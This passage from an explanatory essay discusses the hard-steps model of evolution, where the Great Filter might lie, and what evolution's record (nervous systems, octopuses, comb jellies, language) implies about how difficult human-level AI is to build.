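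Environmental windows and hard steps could also both be real. Hanson notes that if even one hard step remains, Carter's model still applies to the habitable time left after subtracting the time spent waiting for the environment to become suitable. Suppose Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. If complex cells were impossible until 2.2 billion years ago, humans arrived 69 percent of the way through the 3.2 billion years available, close to the 67 percent we would expect on average from two hard steps. If we instead start counting when Earth became fit for humans, 400 million years ago, they arrived 29 percent of the way through, which gives little reason to think that any step in that period was hard.

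Mills and colleagues address some of Hanson's points in the published version, where they discuss planetary conditions that offer only one chance of success and note how little of the sky astronomers have searched. They do not explain why the windows should have opened at even intervals, but this is not a serious gap because the evenness is such weak evidence. The greater difficulty is explaining why the whole sequence took so much of Earth's habitable time.

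### Where would the Great Filter be?

If the past biological steps were easy, the silence of the sky needs another explanation. In a letter to the journal Inference (2022), Hanson showed how the possibilities constrain each other. Let P be the chance that a star has a planet which had reached our level by ten million years ago. Let Q be the chance that life at our level then becomes permanently visible across its galaxy within ten million years. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so the expected number of visible civilisations is

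E = 2 × 10¹¹ × P × Q

We see none. Hanson cautiously concludes that E is below 1,000, so P × Q is below 5 in a billion. Extending the argument to the nearest 100,000 galaxies, which are mostly smaller than ours, lowers the limit to 5 in a trillion. The more likely stars are to produce life at our level, the less likely that life must be to become visible. If one star in 100 had produced it, fewer than one in 2 billion of these civilisations could have become visible.

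This is why Hanson thinks the view of Mills and colleagues implies an enormous filter ahead of us. Civilisations might reliably destroy themselves, or expansion across space might be impossible. Mills and colleagues also mention a science-fiction version of incumbency, in which an older civilisation stops every newcomer from spreading.

The filter could instead be planetary conditions. A planet's mass, composition and distance from its star are largely fixed at the start, and a planet that begins with the wrong ones may never become suitable for intelligent life. On some planets, oxygen might never build up, or might do so too late. Long-lived habitable planets are also rare under the easy-stroll model. The filter could also be the origin of life. Bains and Schulze-Makuch conclude that complex life is likely wherever life exists, so the universe is either nearly empty or a "cosmic zoo".

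In the same exchange of letters, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver objects to treating "life at our level" as a general category, because on Earth it contains only one species. On his view, we could have found no sign of other civilizations simply because other planets have no tendency to produce anything like humans.

Finally, the silence may need no explanation. Mills and colleagues report that most scientists who search for signals from other civilisations do not find it puzzling, because they have examined so little of what they could search. This is a good explanation for why we have not detected a faint signal, but a less convincing answer to Fermi's question, because we would not need a careful search to notice a civilisation that had filled the galaxy. To dismiss Fermi's question, we also have to suppose that civilisations rarely expand or that they leave no obvious traces.

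### What could exoplanets tell us?

Telescopes that analyse the atmospheres of planets around other stars could test some of these possibilities. According to Mills and colleagues, if the origin of life is a hard step, gases produced by life should be rare even on Earth-like planets. If life begins easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should resemble the early Earth, with signs of life but little oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older planets, and signs of technology should be common on planets that are old enough.

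Astronomers can learn much less about the later steps from a planet's atmosphere. Oxygen on many planets would suggest that life and photosynthesis evolve readily, but it would not show that complex cells had evolved, because bacteria can produce oxygen too. If astronomers found many such planets and still no technology, the filter would have to lie in the evolution of complex cells, in a later step towards intelligence, or in the future.

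Snyder-Beattie and colleagues propose another test, using red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars that typically last about a trillion years, some 100 times as long as the Sun. If intelligence depends on several hard steps, and if planets around red dwarfs are as suitable for life as Earth, the extra time should make intelligence between 10,000 and 10 billion times as likely to evolve there, and it would be surprising that we orbit the Sun. The team therefore predicts that something, such as violent flares or planets always keeping the same side facing the star, makes red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less hospitable to complex life. Evidence that these planets are just as habitable as Earth would count against the hard-steps model, however many times complex cells evolved here.

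## What does this imply for arguments from evolution about how hard AI is?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both used human evolution as evidence that human-level artificial intelligence is feasible. If a blind process could produce human intelligence, they reason, engineers can probably produce it too. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom break the argument into four premises:

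1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably build it before long.

The second premise is doubtful if evolving intelligence required hard steps. "Not hard" here means that intelligence evolves on most planets with life. If Carter was right, it evolves on very few of them, and Earth was lucky. An engineer could then infer very little from evolution's success on Earth about how difficult the problem is.

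The third premise also needs support from outside biology, such as evidence that researchers are good at finding clever solutions. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone confident enough in researchers would not need the evolutionary argument, because researchers might solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

In a more literal version of the argument, engineers would rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16, and they judged that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, but nobody knows by how much. This version also depends on the second premise. If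 intelligence evolves on very few planets, engineers might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of them before it produced intelligence once.

### Does our own existence count as evidence?

Whether our existence supports the second premise depends on how observers should reason, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

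They illustrate the difference with an example in which a fair coin toss determines whether God creates ten people (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. The table shows what each rule implies for someone who wakes up in one of the rooms.

| Rule | Before seeing the room number | After learning that it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
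| With self-indication | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

The evolution of intelligence has nothing that corresponds to the room number, because every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet. If the reference class consists of evolved civilisations, self-sampling doesn't change the odds. Self-indication weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our position that it implies. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10^1000 times as many such observers as there would be if it evolved on one in 10^1000. Even if fossils and genes favoured the hard hypothesis by 10^24 to one, someone who started with even odds and accepted self-indication would still favour easy intelligence by 10^976 to one.

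The self-indication rule counts only observers who see what we see, so it does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable. We live late in our planet's habitable period and see no sign of other civilisations. The rule therefore favours hypotheses in which intelligence usually takes a few billion years to evolve and civilisations are common but never spread, which would put the Great Filter ahead of us.

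Many people find it suspicious that self-indication, a rule about observers, can outweigh almost any biological evidence. The rule also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that we live in one. The selection effect is also in dispute. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, rejects it for the origin of life, while *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* proposes a different rule that removes the bias towards universes with many observers.

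### What can other animals tell us?

Under self-sampling, some biological evidence matters much more than the rest. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent or on all of the planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, because observers could have existed without it. Finding human intelligence on Earth doesn't shift the odds in this way, and neither does finding a single origin of anything it required.

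Intelligent animals on other branches are therefore useful evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another to protect hidden food. Elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, appear comparable to the great apes in some respects. Humans could have existed without any of this happening, so it is good evidence that complex learning and tool use are not extremely hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

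Octopus intelligence is weaker evidence about human-level intelligence. An octopus brain may work in a way that cannot be scaled up, much as a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks. *Non-visual photoreceptive brain specification in sea urchin larvae*, a 2025 study, notes that biologists still debate whether the complex brains of octopuses and vertebrates arose independently or from a shared ancestral structure. Even independent origins can depend on shared luck. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The worm-like ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates may likewise have had some obscure feature that made intelligent descendants possible and was very unlikely to evolve.

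Carl Shulman described the remaining possibilities in a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between animals like crows and humans. Or the hard step may have come earlier, if their common ancestor happened to have a type of brain that evolution could easily extend. The last possibility would make it harder to estimate how difficult AI is, because there would be no visible sign of the hard step.

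### Did nervous systems evolve only once?

Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, and allow that they "might therefore have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve". Vermeij's argument is relevant here, although he was writing about the history of life and applying it to AI is an inference. A second nervous system might have evolved in a lineage that died out, or failed because animals with better nervous systems already preyed on the animals that had it. If either was likely, the single known origin is little evidence that nervous systems were hard to evolve. Nor is it evidence that they were easy to evolve, so the second premise still lacks support at this point.

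Nerves may also have a second origin among living animals. Comb jellies, which are transparent marine predators, have nerves and muscles, whereas sponges have neither. Biologists long assumed that sponges were the first group to branch off from the other animals, which fitted a single origin of nerves after the split. In 2008, a genetic study found that comb jellies had branched off first. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* describes two possible explanations, that nerves evolved more than once or that the first animals had them and sponges later lost them.

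Comb jellies do have unusual nervous systems. *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* reports that some of their neurons are fused into a continuous network and that they use many signalling molecules found in no other animals. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, describe this network as a "convergent solution" to coordinating the body. But separate lineages could have arrived at similar arrangements of neurons even if neurons evolved only once, and the unusual features of comb jellies could have built up over more than half a billion years of separate evolution. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, jellyfish neurons almost certainly share an origin with those of animals such as insects and humans, but their relationship to comb-jelly neurons is unclear.

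Whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first remains unsettled. A 2023 analysis of how genes are arranged on chromosomes supported comb jellies, but a later paper challenged its statistics. A November 2025 study in *Science* supported sponges, but the journal retracted it in February 2026. According to Science's *Retraction of Research Article* (2026), one of the problems was an imbalance between the numbers of sponges and comb jellies in the data. Spang and Pisani (2026), in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, call the discussion "far from closed". Resolving the order would not establish how many times neurons evolved, because either order is compatible with one origin or two.

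The dispute is hard to resolve partly because of the kind of information loss Vermeij described. The first two branches may have separated less than five million years apart, and some 600 million years of later mutations have obscured the few genetic differences that arose in that interval. A second origin, if established, would be strong evidence that neurons are not extremely hard to evolve from early animals. But both origins could still have depended on improbable features of those early animals.

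Incumbency can also hide how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom describe a scenario in which nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but few designs can develop into human-level brains. The first design to evolve spreads everywhere and prevents better ones from emerging, so most planets never produce human-level intelligence. On the few that do, it evolves on the usual schedule, and its timing would not reveal how unlikely it was. Anyone who uses incumbency to explain away a unique innovation has to allow for this possibility too.

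### Is language the hard step?

Vermeij expected language to evolve again if evolution were replayed, but of all the supposedly unique innovations, its uniqueness is the hardest to explain by lost evidence. Most of the others are old enough that evidence of further origins could have disappeared, but language is recent.

Language has evolved only once, and one good explanation is that it is so recent that a second origin has had little time to occur. Suppose language takes 20 million years to evolve, on average, once suitable animals exist, which is far too short for a hard step. Even if human language were a million years old, there would be about a 95 percent chance that no other species had evolved it since. The lack of a second origin is therefore almost no evidence that language was hard to evolve.

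Humans may also have prevented intelligence from evolving a second time. Shulman and Bostrom note that people have caused mass extinctions and firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user, so a civilisation should expect to find no other intelligent species on its planet even if intelligence evolves easily. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our extinct relatives, with modern humans driving the others out. Researchers still debate whether we caused the Neanderthals' extinction. If Neanderthals had language, they might have inherited it from an ancestor they shared with us, in which case their language and ours would count as one origin rather than two.

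None of this explains why language did not evolve earlier. Animals had nervous systems for more than half a billion years before humans appeared, with no talking species to hold them back. The first species to investigate its origins could have arrived much sooner, though it would find no predecessors whenever it arrived. The long wait counts against language being very easy to evolve, but part of that time may have been needed for brains to get bigger or oxygen levels to rise. Mills and colleagues raise the possibility that an earlier industrial civilisation existed and left no evidence we could recognise. This is hard to rule out, but there is no positive reason to believe it.

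They are better evidence that human intelligence is less distinctive than it looks. Tool use, abstraction, a sense of self, communication and the passing on of learned behaviour all exist in other lineages. As with feathers and limpets, the number of times intelligence has evolved depends on how it is described. Most of these traits have evolved repeatedly, but the combination that produces technology has appeared only once, so combining them could be a hard step.

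Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, offer a reason to expect that. They identify the genetic code and symbolic language as the two great obstacles to a technological society, which closely match the two hard steps that Carter originally proposed. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. Genes specify the molecular machinery that reads genes. Words mean nothing unless listeners share rules for understanding them, and people acquire and maintain those rules by using words.

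The researchers express this with two equations. If C is the code and I is its interpreter, then

I = f(C) and C = g(I)

Here f is how the code specifies its interpreter, and g is how a working organism or society preserves the code. Evolution has to find a pair that satisfies both equations. Using game theory, the researchers argue that such pairs may sit at saddle points. A ball rolling along the ridge of a saddle towards the ridge's lowest point will fall down one side if it is nudged even slightly. Similarly, a population could approach a shared code and then lose it through errors or because some individuals exploit the others' signals.

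This argument does not depend on how many times language evolved, so Vermeij's objection does not affect it. But the researchers present it as a conjecture, and even if the path is narrow, one population may complete it fairly soon if many start down it. To show that language is a hard step, one would also need to know how often populations start down the path and how often they fail.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last produced humans, the other four should be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell within the last 6 million is about 0.5 percent. Language could be the one recent hard step, but it is unlikely that both language and a separate leap in intelligence were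 hard.

Which steps were hard matters for AI because engineers can skip many of the early ones. They already have computers and electricity, so they do not need to reinvent the cell or the multicellular body. A hard step in the development of brains or language would be more relevant.

### What has AI progress changed?

When Shulman and Bostrom published their paper in 2012, human evolution was the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. Engineers now have much more direct evidence about what they can build. By late 2026, AI systems could prove mathematical theorems and write working software, and researchers could test which tasks were still beyond them. We learn far more about the remaining difficulty from these tests than from the number of times nervous systems evolved.

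Engineering something can be easier than evolving it. Shulman's examples are controlled fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which people achieved and evolution did not. Evolution mostly works through small random changes to existing organisms, which persist if they help at once. Engineers can plan ahead, use theory and accept many useless prototypes along the way. If human intelligence required several hard steps, that would remove one argument for expecting AI to be feasible, but it would not show that AI is infeasible.

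The success of AI also doesn't show that the steps were easy for evolution. Current language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is itself a product of the steps in dispute. In the terms used by Prokopenko and colleagues, a model in training receives a working code and many examples of people using it, so it doesn't have to establish the code and its interpreter together from nothing. Artificial agents that developed an open-ended language without any human data would be better evidence of how hard that is. But their designers would still have chosen the environment and the goals, and it would be difficult to tell how much those choices had helped.
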